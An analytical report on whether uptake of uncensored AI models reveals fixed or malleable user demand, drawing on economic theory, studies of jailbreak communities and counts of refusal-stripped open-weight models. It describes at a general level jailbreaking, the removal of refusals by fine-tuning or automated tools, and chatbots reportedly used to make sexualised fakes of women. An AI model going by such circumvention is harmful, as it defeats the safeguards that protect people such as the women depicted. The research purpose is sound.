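# Demand for uncensored AI models: does it show that user preferences are fixed?

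## The question and how it could be tested

An uncensored AI model is one built or altered to rarely refuse requests. Most people encounter AI through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which refuse some requests. If a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, or in many settings for explicit fiction, the assistant declines or gives part of what the user wanted with a warning. Developers decide what their assistants refuse. They train their models to decline certain requests, write standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and often run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A refusal norm is a developer's rule about what its assistant declines, together with the expectation that users form from it.

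People who want something that a norm rules out have several ways to get it. Some write a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Others switch to open-weight models, which several companies release and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Hobbyists publish fine-tunes of these models (versions trained further) with most of the refusals removed. Some developers also offer a permissive mode, a setting that allows content that their default product or most rivals refuse. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known product of this kind.

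Downloads, users, requests and payments measure how much people use uncensored models, which this report calls uptake. They record what people did under the conditions they faced, including refusals. High uptake therefore does not necessarily show that people want AI without limits and that refusals merely stand in their way, though that is the obvious reading.

### Why it matters to developers

Whether user preferences are fixed bears on how much choice developers have in how their assistants behave. In *The importance of AI character*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that the stable dispositions of AI systems, such as how obedient, honest or cooperative they are and when, will have large effects on society, and that companies should choose them with care. What they regard as the main objection to this position is that companies compete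 on profit, user satisfaction and public approval, which may push the leading models into a narrow range of behaviour, where they are as helpful as possible, never refuse in some contexts, and are perhaps sycophantic too. Competition may instead make character customisable, so that users end up with whatever characters they prefer. The objection adds that human instructions constrain character further, because a user who really wants something will ignore an AI's objections or tell it to behave differently, and many users will be able to override its character by jailbreaking, fine-tuning or other means.

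If all that is right, a company that trains a scrupulous assistant achieves little beyond losing some customers.

MacAskill and Davidson concede that these pressures narrow the range a good deal, but deny that they settle everything within it. Companies with quite different cultures succeed side by side, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Users often don't fully know what they want. Someone who asks an AI about how to vote may have weak views on both the choice and how best to think it through, and would be happy with many kinds of answer. Some behaviour also drives away very few users, because those who find it mildly annoying do not mind enough to switch.

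The reply most relevant to uncensored models is about path-dependence, the way early choices limit later ones. On this argument, the public does not yet have firm expectations about how AI should behave and will form them from the AIs it has already encountered. MacAskill and Davidson describe two possible outcomes, either of which could sustain itself. People might expect AIs to have ethical commitments and be horrified when one helps with something wrong. Or they might see AIs as pure tools, in which case help with anything legal would feel natural and companies would build AIs to meet that expectation.

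They offer this as plausible, without measurements. Their precedents are the large shifts in public attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition. Those shifts were in what people approve of, which is not quite the same as what they want to use in private. Someone can expect assistants to refuse explicit requests, think they are right to refuse, and still download a model that doesn't.

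In the essay's main text, MacAskill and Davidson discuss jailbreaking only as a way around an AI's character. They discuss fine-tuning in that role too, but also as a source of customisation and as a practice that the public might come to tolerate or criticise. They don't use either as evidence about preferences. A defender of the objection could do so, however, by arguing that if people take this much trouble to escape refusals, the demand seems to exist already, and no amount of careful character design will remove it.

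### Two views of demand

The fixed-demand view, on which users' wants are given and refusals only suppress or divert them, rests on four premises.

1. People bring their wants to an assistant from outside it, from their temperament, their work, their sexuality or their curiosity.
2. Neither an answer nor a refusal changes those wants.
3. A refusal therefore acts only on cost. The user goes without, or spends more time, skill, money or nerve to get the same thing elsewhere.
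4. There is an elsewhere, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and because rival developers gain by serving customers whom others turn away.

It follows that uptake reveals a demand which existed all along, and that refusal norms will drift towards it.

The malleable-demand view is that the assistants people use partly shape what they want from assistants. Its premises run differently.

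1. Many users have no settled opinion about what an assistant ought to do for them.
2. They form one from the assistants they use, and from other users who have done the same.
3. Their expectations then alter what they ask for, and what they resent not getting.
4. Developers build for the demand they observe, so that an early norm can confirm itself.

On these premises, today's uptake is partly a product of today's norms, and other norms would have produced a different figure.

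The fixed-demand view implies that refusals are futile only if premise 4 holds, and premise 4 can fail while the others stand. If the alternatives are troublesome enough, most people with a fixed want will go without, and the refusal will have worked as its designers intended. Malleable preferences, meanwhile, don't always help a developer who wants to keep its refusals. One way refusals might shape wants is reactance, wanting something more because somebody has forbidden it, and in that case a strict norm would increase the demand it is meant to discourage. The two views can also both be right, about different people or different kinds of content.

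### Where wants come from

Economists and philosophers have disputed the same point for decades, over music, heroin and advertising. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave the case for stable tastes its purest form. Tastes, they proposed, neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people, so an economist who meets a change in behaviour should look for a change in prices or incomes. What makes this less odd than it sounds is how much they count as a price. In their model a household gets no satisfaction directly from the things it buys. It gets satisfaction (utility, U) from "commodities", Z, which it makes for itself out of purchased goods X, its own time t, its skills and training S, and other inputs Y:

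U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ)

A commodity has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", which is the cost of making one more unit. This includes the money spent on goods and the value of the time used. The household's skill affects how much of each it needs. For example, the commodity might be an explicit short story, which takes a model, an evening and some knowledge of software to make. If someone then publishes a program that makes uncensored models easy to run, the story takes ten minutes instead of an evening, and its shadow price falls sharply. More people will make such stories, although nobody likes them any more than before.

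Stigler and Becker apply the same reasoning to exposure. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write the appreciation of music, M, as a product of listening time and musical skill, and let the skill at time j grow with past listening and with education E:

M = M(tₘ, Sₘ), where Sₘ at time j = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

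Past listening makes each later hour of listening yield more appreciation. This lowers the shadow price of appreciation, so consumption rises while the utility function U stays the same. Similarly, a person who uses a permissive assistant more after a month with it may only have become better at using it.

They admit that their thesis allows no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by the explanations it yields. That is difficult because an economist can redescribe almost any change in wants as a change in some hidden cost or skill. The distinction may hardly matter to a developer. If a year with a permissive product builds habits and know-how that raise use for a decade, the product has shaped demand, whether economists call the change one of preferences or of skills. Testing can settle the narrower question of whether the same person, offered the same options on equally easy terms, would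 choose differently after using another assistant for a while.

Stigler and Becker's approach also fits poorly with treating uptake as a count of people with a special appetite for uncensored models. If eight people in a hundred use one, Stigler and Becker would look for whatever makes it easier or less expensive for those eight to use.

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, started from the opposite position, that markets and other economic institutions influence people's values and tastes as well as allocating goods. He defines preferences broadly as reasons for behaviour, including habits, commitments and ways of interpreting a situation. He thinks people mostly acquire them much as they acquire an accent. Mere exposure can create a lasting liking, and practising a task can change seemingly unrelated opinions. Bowles cites experiments in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave subjects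 different sets of tasks and, within four hours, shifted attitudes ranging from how to organise a work group to abstract values about the individual and society. He acknowledges that little of the evidence for his main claims would convince a confirmed sceptic.

Conformity is another channel, and Bowles gives it a model that shows how two opposite norms could each hold steady. Suppose that people hold one of two traits, x or y. Let p be the share who hold x, and bₓ and b_y the benefits that each trait brings. Let α be the weight of conformity against benefit, σ the strength of the pull towards the common trait, and k the share at which that pull is zero. The rate at which x reproduces itself in the population is

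rₓ = ασ(p − k) + (1 − α)(bₓ − b_y) + 1

and the rate for y is the same with the signs of the two differences reversed. Trait x spreads when ασ(p − k) is greater than (1 − α)(b_y − bₓ).

Here x is the expectation that assistants refuse some things and y the expectation that they obey. The values are invented: α = 0.5, σ = 1, k = 0.5, and a benefit from y that exceeds the benefit from x by 0.2 however many people hold it. Then x spreads if p is above 0.7 and dies out if p is below. A population that starts with 75 per cent holding x ends up all holding x, even though y would serve its members better, while one that starts at 65 per cent ends up all holding y. If α is zero, y takes over from any starting point. The path-dependence that MacAskill and Davidson describe is therefore at least coherent. Whether it happens in practice depends largely on α, which has to be measured and reflects how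 far users copy each other rather than judge for themselves.

People can also stop wanting what they cannot get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, questioned judging social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, because the arrangements may have shaped those wants. The psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of dissonance reduction, which Bowles discusses, may explain how this happens. In Festinger's example, a factory worker is promoted to foreman and has to give orders, which conflicts with his old opinions, and he soon adopts a foreman's opinions. Someone who regularly uses an assistant that refuses some requests might similarly stop wanting what it refuses. This is the opposite of reactance, though both fit the view that demand is malleable.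 A study that reports only average effects could miss both if they cancelled out.

The dispute between John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek concerns the role of producers in creating wants. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that in a rich society the process that satisfies wants also creates many of them, most plainly through advertising, and that wants created this way cannot be urgent. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* points out that he thought one could make an admirable case for satisfying wants with frivolous or even immoral origins. He objected, however, to wants that do not originate with the person who has them.

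In his reply, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepted almost all of Galbraith's premise. He wrote that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else because they see others enjoying it. Nobody would crave Jane Austen's novels in a world without novels, but he didn't think this made the craving less worthwhile. He denied that any particular producer can determine what consumers want, because each seller is one influence among many, customers still choose between sellers' offers, and the example of other people outweighs a seller's pressure. Stigler and Becker rejected Galbraith on other grounds. In their account, advertising changes what buyers believe a product will do for them, which works like a fall in its price. Launching a permissive mode would have some of that effect, since users would learn that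 such a mode exists.

Even if products create part of the demand for uncensored models, it does not follow that the demand is trivial or that developers may disregard it, because a want's origin does not determine its worth. Hayek's denial depends on competition between sellers, and he concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine wants. MacAskill and Davidson expect only a handful of leading AI companies, which may copy one another, and possibly just one at the decisive time. That would weaken Hayek's argument, unless open-weight models keep the number of effective sellers high.

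### Four tests

A level of uptake at a single date fits either view. What can tell them apart is behaviour when something changes.

The displacement test measures whether use moves elsewhere when one source closes, such as when a website removes a model or a company withdraws a setting. If demand is fixed, the same amount of use should reappear, provided that the alternatives are about as good and as easy to reach. If the product had been sustaining the demand, part of the use should vanish. The test requires measuring use of the alternatives, which can be hard when people run them on their own computers.

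The release test applies in the opposite situation, when a developer or a government lifts a restriction. A prompt jump in use to a stable level favours the fixed-demand view, because it suggests that people already wanted the product. The evidence is stronger if people who have lived under strict norms reach the same level as people who have lived under lax ones. If demand is malleable, use should climb gradually as people get used to the new product and to each other's use of it, and the level they reach should depend partly on which assistants they used before. Curiosity can also cause a jump in the opening weeks, so the level some months later is better evidence.

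Both of these tests rely on events that affect whole populations, so other changes happening at the same time could explain the results. The exposure test avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to different assistants, or to different information, and see whether they come to want different things. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a later difference must come from the exposure. If demand is fixed, the groups should not differ in what they want. However, a two-week trial that finds no change is weak evidence about the effects of five years of daily use.

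The last test, persistence, checks whether a change in demand outlasts its cause. Someone who uses a permissive assistant because it is free this month is responding to an incentive and should return to old habits when the offer ends, while someone whose preferences have changed should keep the new habit. This follows Bowles's reasoning that an institution can alter behaviour through incentives and constraints alone, so showing that it has changed preferences requires finding the new preference at work in situations other than the one that formed it.

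### Friction

The main obstacle in all four tests is friction, meaning the effort, skill, money or risk it takes to get a less restricted system. Let vᵢ be how much more person i values such a system than the ordinary assistant, and let c be the friction. Person i adopts the system when vᵢ > c, and uptake is the number of people who do. An observer sees uptake but not vᵢ or c. If c falls while every vᵢ stays the same, uptake rises, and a chart of downloads looks the same as it would if people had come to want the system more.

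Friction confounds each test in a different way. After a closure, use may not reappear elsewhere because the next source is harder to reach, even if every former user still wants an uncensored model. After a release, use may rise slowly because people need time to learn how to use the model; Stigler and Becker explain slow responses to new conditions this way, with tastes held constant. In a randomised trial, people given a permissive assistant may use such systems more afterwards because they have learned how. That skill persists, so a lasting rise in use does not prove a lasting change in wants. The remedy in each case is to compare people who face equal friction, or to ask what they would choose if access were equally easy, but few records of real use allow this.

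An invented case shows how much a single figure can leave out. A hundred people use the same assistant, which refuses explicit fiction and also mistakenly refuses many harmless requests. Getting an uncensored model takes four hours of effort, and eight of the hundred adopt it.

The eight may have a fixed taste for explicit fiction and want it enough to give up ten hours for it, while the other ninety-two may have no interest in it.

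The refusals may instead have created the demand. In that case, nobody wanted an uncensored model at first, but the clumsy refusals irritated eight people so much that they became willing to spend five hours on a model that never refuses.

Alternatively, a weak taste may be common, but the effort needed to satisfy it may stop most people from acting on it. Suppose thirty people would like explicit fiction. Eight would spend up to five hours to get it, and the other twenty-two would spend up to two. If getting it takes four hours, only the eight will do it.

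The developer first softens its refusals, so that the assistant answers the harmless requests but still declines explicit fiction. Later it opens a permissive mode that allows explicit fiction but takes a few minutes of the user's time. Finally, it closes the mode and restores all the old refusals. The table gives the number of people at each stage who use a less restricted system, either the uncensored model or the permissive mode.

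| | Fixed taste | Provoked by refusals | Weak taste, held back by friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Refusals soften | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Permissive mode opens | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| Mode closes, old refusals return | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Softer refusals reveal provoked demand because they remove the cause of the irritation. Uptake of the uncensored model then falls at once, or slowly if resentment lingers. The permissive mode reveals weak taste, since thirty people will spend a few minutes on what only eight would spend four hours on. When the mode closes, all eight people with a fixed taste return to the uncensored model, which is complete displacement. The eight provoked users also return, because of the old irritation. Of the thirty with a weak taste, twenty-two give up. That loss would look like the end of demand the product had created to someone who observed only the closure,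 even though nobody's taste changed at any stage. Someone who measured uptake only before and after the changes would find eight users both times, so they could not tell the three groups apart.

The case is harder to interpret if preferences do change. Suppose that after a year with the permissive mode, the twenty-two are willing to spend five hours to get explicit fiction instead of two. When the mode closes, all thirty will get the uncensored model. But all thirty would also get it if their preferences had stayed the same and they had learned enough about the software to cut the effort from four hours to one and a half. Telling these explanations apart would require offering them an unfamiliar system that again takes four hours and on which their old skills are useless. All thirty will adopt it if their preferences have changed, but only eight will if they have just gained skill.

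## Jailbreak communities

Jailbreaking is the easiest way around a refusal because users don't need to install new software or switch assistants. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes how the hobby spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as people posted screenshots of the assistant breaking its own rules, particularly on Twitter and Reddit. Attacks on machine-learning models already existed, but most took technical skill. Anyone who could write English could try to jailbreak a chatbot and see immediately whether it had worked.

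### Size and platforms

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites, and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them, and traced these to 803 accounts. Most of the jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September websites carried more than 75 per cent of the new ones.

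The best-known gathering place was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum with about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues described it. It had over 229,000 on 18 December 2025, the day Reddit banned it, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Membership had grown seventeenfold, but ChatGPT had grown too. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the forum went from roughly 1.4 members per 10,000 weekly users to 2.9. Even this doubling is hard to interpret, because a forum's membership accumulates (few people leave) while a weekly count covers only current users.

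Reddit's notice cited its rule against interfering with normal use of the site and gave no details. Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, a copy of a WIRED report, adds that WIRED had alerted Reddit to a thread there in which someone asked for a sexualised fake made from a woman's photograph and another member supplied one. Reddit removed both posts. It is unclear whether the thread also led to the ban.

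Other platforms also restricted jailbreaking. PiunikaWeb reports that the code-sharing site GitHub was removing jailbreak repositories, and that X (formerly Twitter) had changed its terms to ban jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, so that users who did it could lose their accounts. The ban also covers the many people who use Grok on X.

The remaining groups are spread across several platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a firm that tracks online threats, says in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that each platform now has its own role. Newcomers find jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, groups develop them together on Discord, and sellers trade on Telegram. He thinks X is used for promotion, but says this is an impression, not a finding from data.

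The Reddit ban could have tested whether closing a forum reduces jailbreaking or moves it elsewhere. PiunikaWeb says that Discord servers were filling up with former members but gives no count, and a count would not have been enough. Prompt sharing had already moved from Reddit and Discord to websites in 2023 without such a ban, so some of the newcomers might have joined Discord anyway. People can also keep using old prompts on the same assistants after a forum closes. A better test would compare how many people tried to jailbreak an assistant before and after the ban, but only the developers are in a position to know that.

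### What a membership count measures

The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues found in r/ChatGPTJailbreak came from 183 accounts, equal to about 1.4 per cent of its membership. This is close to a rule of thumb that the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularised: about 90 per cent of an online community only read, 9 per cent contribute a little and 1 per cent write most of the material. The count leaves out people who only commented, so it understates participation somewhat.

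Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks across all the platforms, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each, and one Discord user refined and posted 36 over 250 days. A rise in the number of posts could therefore come from a few enthusiasts posting more often.

A membership figure doesn't show what the silent majority of members wanted. Some presumably copied prompts and used them every day, while others joined after reading a news story and never came back. Researchers were there too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who study attacks on models, mentions a team that collected forum discussions as data. The figure also leaves out people who read a public forum without joining it and those who share jailbreaks elsewhere. Shen and colleagues' data includes 176 jailbreak prompts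 from r/ChatGPT, a general forum with 2.3 million members, not far short of the 225 from the specialist forum.

Refusals and safety updates can bring people back to these forums, because jailbreaks stop working. When Shen and colleagues tried their prompts on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71 per cent of the prompts succeeded less than one time in ten. Someone who still wants the same thing then has to return for a new prompt. More traffic after an update may therefore mean only that jailbreaking has become harder.

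### Why people do it

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached those who were most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The group included engineers, academics, an artist, a student and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. It was mostly male. The researchers approached twelve non-male practitioners, and four agreed to take part.

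The study used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what interviewees say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. The researchers attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags into categories and looked for relations between them. They stopped recruiting when further interviews added little. They did not report exactly how many interviewees held each view, because one person's unusual reason can matter as much to a theory as a common one. Instead, they used "most" for more than 14 of the 28 interviewees, "many" or "several" for 7 to 13, "some" for 4 to 6 and "few" for 2 or 3.

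Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly out of interest, and most did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Curiosity about what the models could do was another strong motive, and some were making art. Many worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses in public. One wanted people to see that safeguards fail against a clever opponent, so that they would not trust OpenAI's chief executive to control more powerful systems. Many also mentioned the recognition a popular post brings, and some did the work for a living.

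Jailbreakers described several goals that they plainly did not want for their own sake. One game was to make a model explain how to raise the dead. The answer is useless, and the player's reward is getting the model to give it.

The interviewees' behaviour also depended on other people's example. One thought the core of the scene was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, who took up each other's ideas as improvising actors do. Another had received a complaint that he was turning jailbreaks into "a new passion" by publicising them. Hayek's point that people learn what to want by watching others fits this group well.

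The study provides little evidence about people who jailbreak models to use the answers. Its definition of the activity excludes malice, it focuses on people who share their methods openly, and it mostly leaves out interviewees' ordinary uses of the models. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The findings describe the most visible contributors in the first two months, before the forums grew to hundreds of thousands of members.

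### Which motives depend on the refusal

People jailbreak models for several reasons besides paid work and online fame. Some want the refused content itself, like the person who asked Reddit for the fake photograph. Others enjoy the challenge. Still others do it in protest, because they think a company has no business deciding what they may read or write. Protest is hard to find in the interviews. The researchers used the tags "censorship" and "unwanted safety", but left them uncategorised.

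The last reason is to get a harmless request answered. This often comes up in security work, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted an argument about prompts that others had treated as a jailbreak of an Anthropic model. The argument was that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that a model that could not answer them would be worse at fixing bugs (Willison, 2026).

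If assistants stopped refusing requests, jailbreaking would end in all four cases, but the cases would differ in what users still wanted.

| Reason for jailbreaking | What is left if the assistant stops refusing |
|---|---|
| Wanting the refused content | The same requests, now made openly |
| Enjoying the challenge | A liking for puzzles, with no puzzle here |
| Protesting against the rule | An opinion about such rules, with no rule to defy |
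| Getting a harmless request answered | The harmless request, which the assistant now answers |

Demand that comes from challenge or protest can't be a fixed want for unrestricted answers that existed before the refusal, because it is a response to the refusal. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees defined the activity as getting a model to do what its creators did not want, which is possible only if the creators object to something. People with harmless requests do want something before they are refused, but an assistant that refused more accurately would satisfy them, and they would have no reason to look for one that never refuses.

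Stigler and Becker could defend stable tastes against part of this by saying that the liking for puzzles never changed and chatbots only made a new kind of puzzle very easy to get. They may well be right. If so, the point that matters to a developer is that people who like puzzles can also satisfy the taste with chess or lock-picking, and their jailbreaks are no evidence that they would use an uncensored model if they had one.

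### Reactance

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm offered an explanation of why prohibiting something might make people want it more. When somebody removes or threatens a freedom that people believe they have, they feel an urge to restore it, which Brehm called reactance. They may do the forbidden thing, do something similar, or resent whoever forbade it, and the lost option becomes more attractive to them. The urge is stronger when the freedom is important to them and when the threat is serious.

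In an experiment that Brehm and colleagues published the same year, students rated several records and expected to choose one to keep. Those who learned that their third-ranked record was no longer available tended to rate it more highly than before. Michael Mazis, Robert Settle and Dennis Leslie (1973) found something similar outside the laboratory. After Miami banned detergents containing phosphates, women there rated them as more effective than did women in Tampa, where they were still on sale. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the women in Miami had also had to wash clothes with the substitutes and may have learned that the old products were better.

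If refusals work like this, the norm itself may create some of the desire for the refused content. But in Brehm's theory, a refusal provokes reactance only if people thought they had the freedom to begin with. A user who expects software to obey will feel that a refusal takes something away, while one who has always known assistants to decline certain requests may not. A norm that most users accept should therefore provoke less reactance, as one would expect if the path-dependence that MacAskill and Davidson describe is real. By the same reasoning, a developer that allows something for a year and then withdraws it should expect more anger than one that never allowed it.

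None of this evidence involves AI, and Inie and colleagues did not measure reactance. Their interviewees' playful tone doesn't suggest much reactance, but people who enjoy refusals as a game are probably the least likely to be angered by them.

### How much demand would remain

Leaving aside the hobbyists and the protesters, some people clearly want the content itself, which supports the case for fixed demand. The member who asked for the fake photograph wanted the picture. Making such images was little challenge, since The Star (2025), summarising the same WIRED investigation, reports that WIRED could produce them in its own tests by giving mainstream chatbots basic requests in plain English. The traders on Telegram presumably also have customers who are paying for a result.

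Permissive products have not ended jailbreaking. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* comments on a report by the technology site 404 Media about a group devoted to getting past Grok's limits. Its members may want content that even Grok refuses, or they may like defeating limits and have moved on to the next one. The group's existence alone is not enough to tell which.

None of these sources measures how common each motive is. Inie and colleagues come closest, reporting that more than half their interviewees did it for fun, but a sample of the most active posters cannot represent members who only read, and those members may have different motives. Copying someone else's prompt offers little challenge, so a person who does it repeatedly is more likely to want the output, whether that is forbidden material or help with something harmless that the assistant mistakenly refused.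 If so, the interviews overstate the share of demand that refusals create. Checking this would require looking at what people ask for once a copied jailbreak has worked, and then asking them whether they had first tried the request without it.

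## Uncensored open-weight models

A jailbreak may stop working whenever the developer updates the assistant, but anyone who downloads an uncensored open-weight model can run it offline on their own computer for as long as they like. Most people who publish these models use Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that shows download counts for most models. Researchers studying how widely people use uncensored models have mostly started by counting the ones on the site.

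### Growth since 2023

The first language models that the public could download were not trained to refuse requests. In 2023 companies released open-weight chat models trained to decline some requests, and hobbyists published versions that declined far fewer. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that the number of these versions grew faster after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and again after the French company Mistral released its models that autumn. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

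Hobbyists work with whatever open models are popular. 10a Labs, an AI security company, found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that models of Chinese origin made up 1 per cent of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. It attributes this to the wide availability of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than to a preference for Chinese models. Sokhansanj observed that growth in uncensored versions also slowed when fewer notable base models came out in 2025. So the number of uncensored releases partly reflects how many base models AI companies supply.

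The number of uncensored models also reflects how much some people enjoy making them. 10a Labs describes one account that altered models from 72 families in 79 days, and users seem unlikely to have been waiting for a new one almost every day. Other makers object to models' refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes refusals, complained to the American broadcaster NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which he called "a stifling intellectual climate". He resembles the jailbreakers who act in protest, except that his program also serves people who have no interest in his cause.

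WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Hobbyists use the term for models whose refusals have been removed by one common method.

### Three counts

The three studies that have counted uncensored models most carefully disagree about how many there are.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
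|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Selection | Keywords | Keywords, then links between models and datasets | Keywords, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Models found | 8,608 | 11,598 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Downloads | 43.1 million in total | 15,461 per model on average | Not reported |

Sokhansanj searched for repositories of text-generating models (pages that usually hold one model each) whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay". Many people make models for storytelling or companionship without trying to change what the models refuse, so including "roleplay" probably added a good number of ordinary models.

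Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models on 50 unsafe requests. On average they complied with 80 per cent of the requests, compared with 19 per cent for five unaltered models. This confirms that models advertised as uncensored mostly are. But 18 of the 20 had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the test does not show whether models listed because of the term "roleplay" are also uncensored.

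Lin and colleagues tried to rely less on labels. They gathered 17,104 candidate models and recorded which models and datasets each had come from. They then trained a classifier on 1,218 models that their publishers or a specialist directory described as uncensored, and 1,218 whose developers documented safety training. The classifier judged every other candidate partly by its related models and datasets, so a model trained on a toxic dataset was likely to count as uncensored even if its page did not mention refusals. The researchers tested 84 of the models it classified as uncensored and found that they answered 69 per cent of harmful questions, against 23 per cent for models with safeguards.

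Their definition explains much of their high download figure. They call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether somebody removed them or nobody added them. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model is Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model with almost 20 million downloads. Multiplying their average of 15,461 downloads per model by their number of models gives about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total. Seven models from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for roughly 73 million of these, and most people presumably downloaded them for reasons unrelated to refusals. Without those seven, the average falls to about 9,200. Even that is far more than a typical model gets, since fewer than 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

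10a Labs used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to sort 17,727 keyword search results, and GPT-5 rejected 30.3 per cent as false hits. 10a Labs did not check the sorting against human judgement, so it is unknown how often GPT-5 was wrong or how many of the remaining models belong in the set.

10a Labs also counted original models separately from copies. Most home computers can't comfortably run a large model at full size, so other people compress the originals and republish them, on average 2.4 times each. Lin and colleagues included compressed copies in their total, and these make up 8,647 of their 11,598 models. Without them, just under 3,000 remain, which is close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. However, the two studies cover different periods, and Lin and colleagues' remainder includes blends of several models. The two counts of distinct uncensored models are still closer than the studies' overall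 totals suggest.

The copies are only a rough sign of demand. The most prolific copier, an account called mradermacher, takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions about them. But another account has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which only 6 per cent were uncensored, and its owner seems to convert nearly everything, whether or not people want it.

### Downloads and users

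Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. As Sokhansanj points out, someone who runs a model on a new computer or a freshly rented server may download it again each time. Software can also download a model that nobody then uses. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined Hugging Face's internal records and found that outdated programs keep loading models from before 2023. They therefore counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Three of the old models on Lin and colleagues' list, all called GPT-Neo, have a combined 24 million raw downloads, and automatic loading could explain many of those.

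Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. People can also get uncensored models elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to other large platforms.

Uncensored models seem to account for a small share of all downloads on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues give total downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 as 2.2 billion in one place and 1.7 billion in another. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads would be 2 per cent of the first figure or 2.5 per cent of the second. The real share is probably lower, because the 43.1 million includes repeated downloads that Longpre and colleagues removed from their totals. But those totals cover image generators and small models that other software uses to search or sort text, so the uncensored share could be higher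 among models that people talk to.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected the data, almost as many as all 8,608 uncensored repositories together. Anyone who can install it can just as easily install an uncensored version, which is also free and about as capable, so the effort of running a model at home can't explain why the ordinary version is so much more popular. Businesses and automated systems must account for many of its downloads, and some home users may not know that uncensored versions exist. Still, if most people wanted to be rid of refusals, the uncensored versions should be much more popular among people who already run their own models.

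### The automated tool of November 2025

Removing refusals used to take specialist knowledge. Weidmann's program, Heretic, automated the work, and the first models made with it appeared in November 2025. An economist would call this a supply shock, a sudden change in how easily people can produce something. It is useful here because there is no reason to think that what the public wanted also changed that month.

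10a Labs counted an average of about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had published at least one grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

Comparing those two averages probably exaggerates the tool's effect, because output may already have been well above 89 a month by the autumn of 2025. The tool accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If 338 a month is about right for that period, the other 46 per cent comes to about 155 a month, which is also far more than 89. Some of these may also have been made with the tool, since about a fifth of the originals in the study carry no sign of how they were made.

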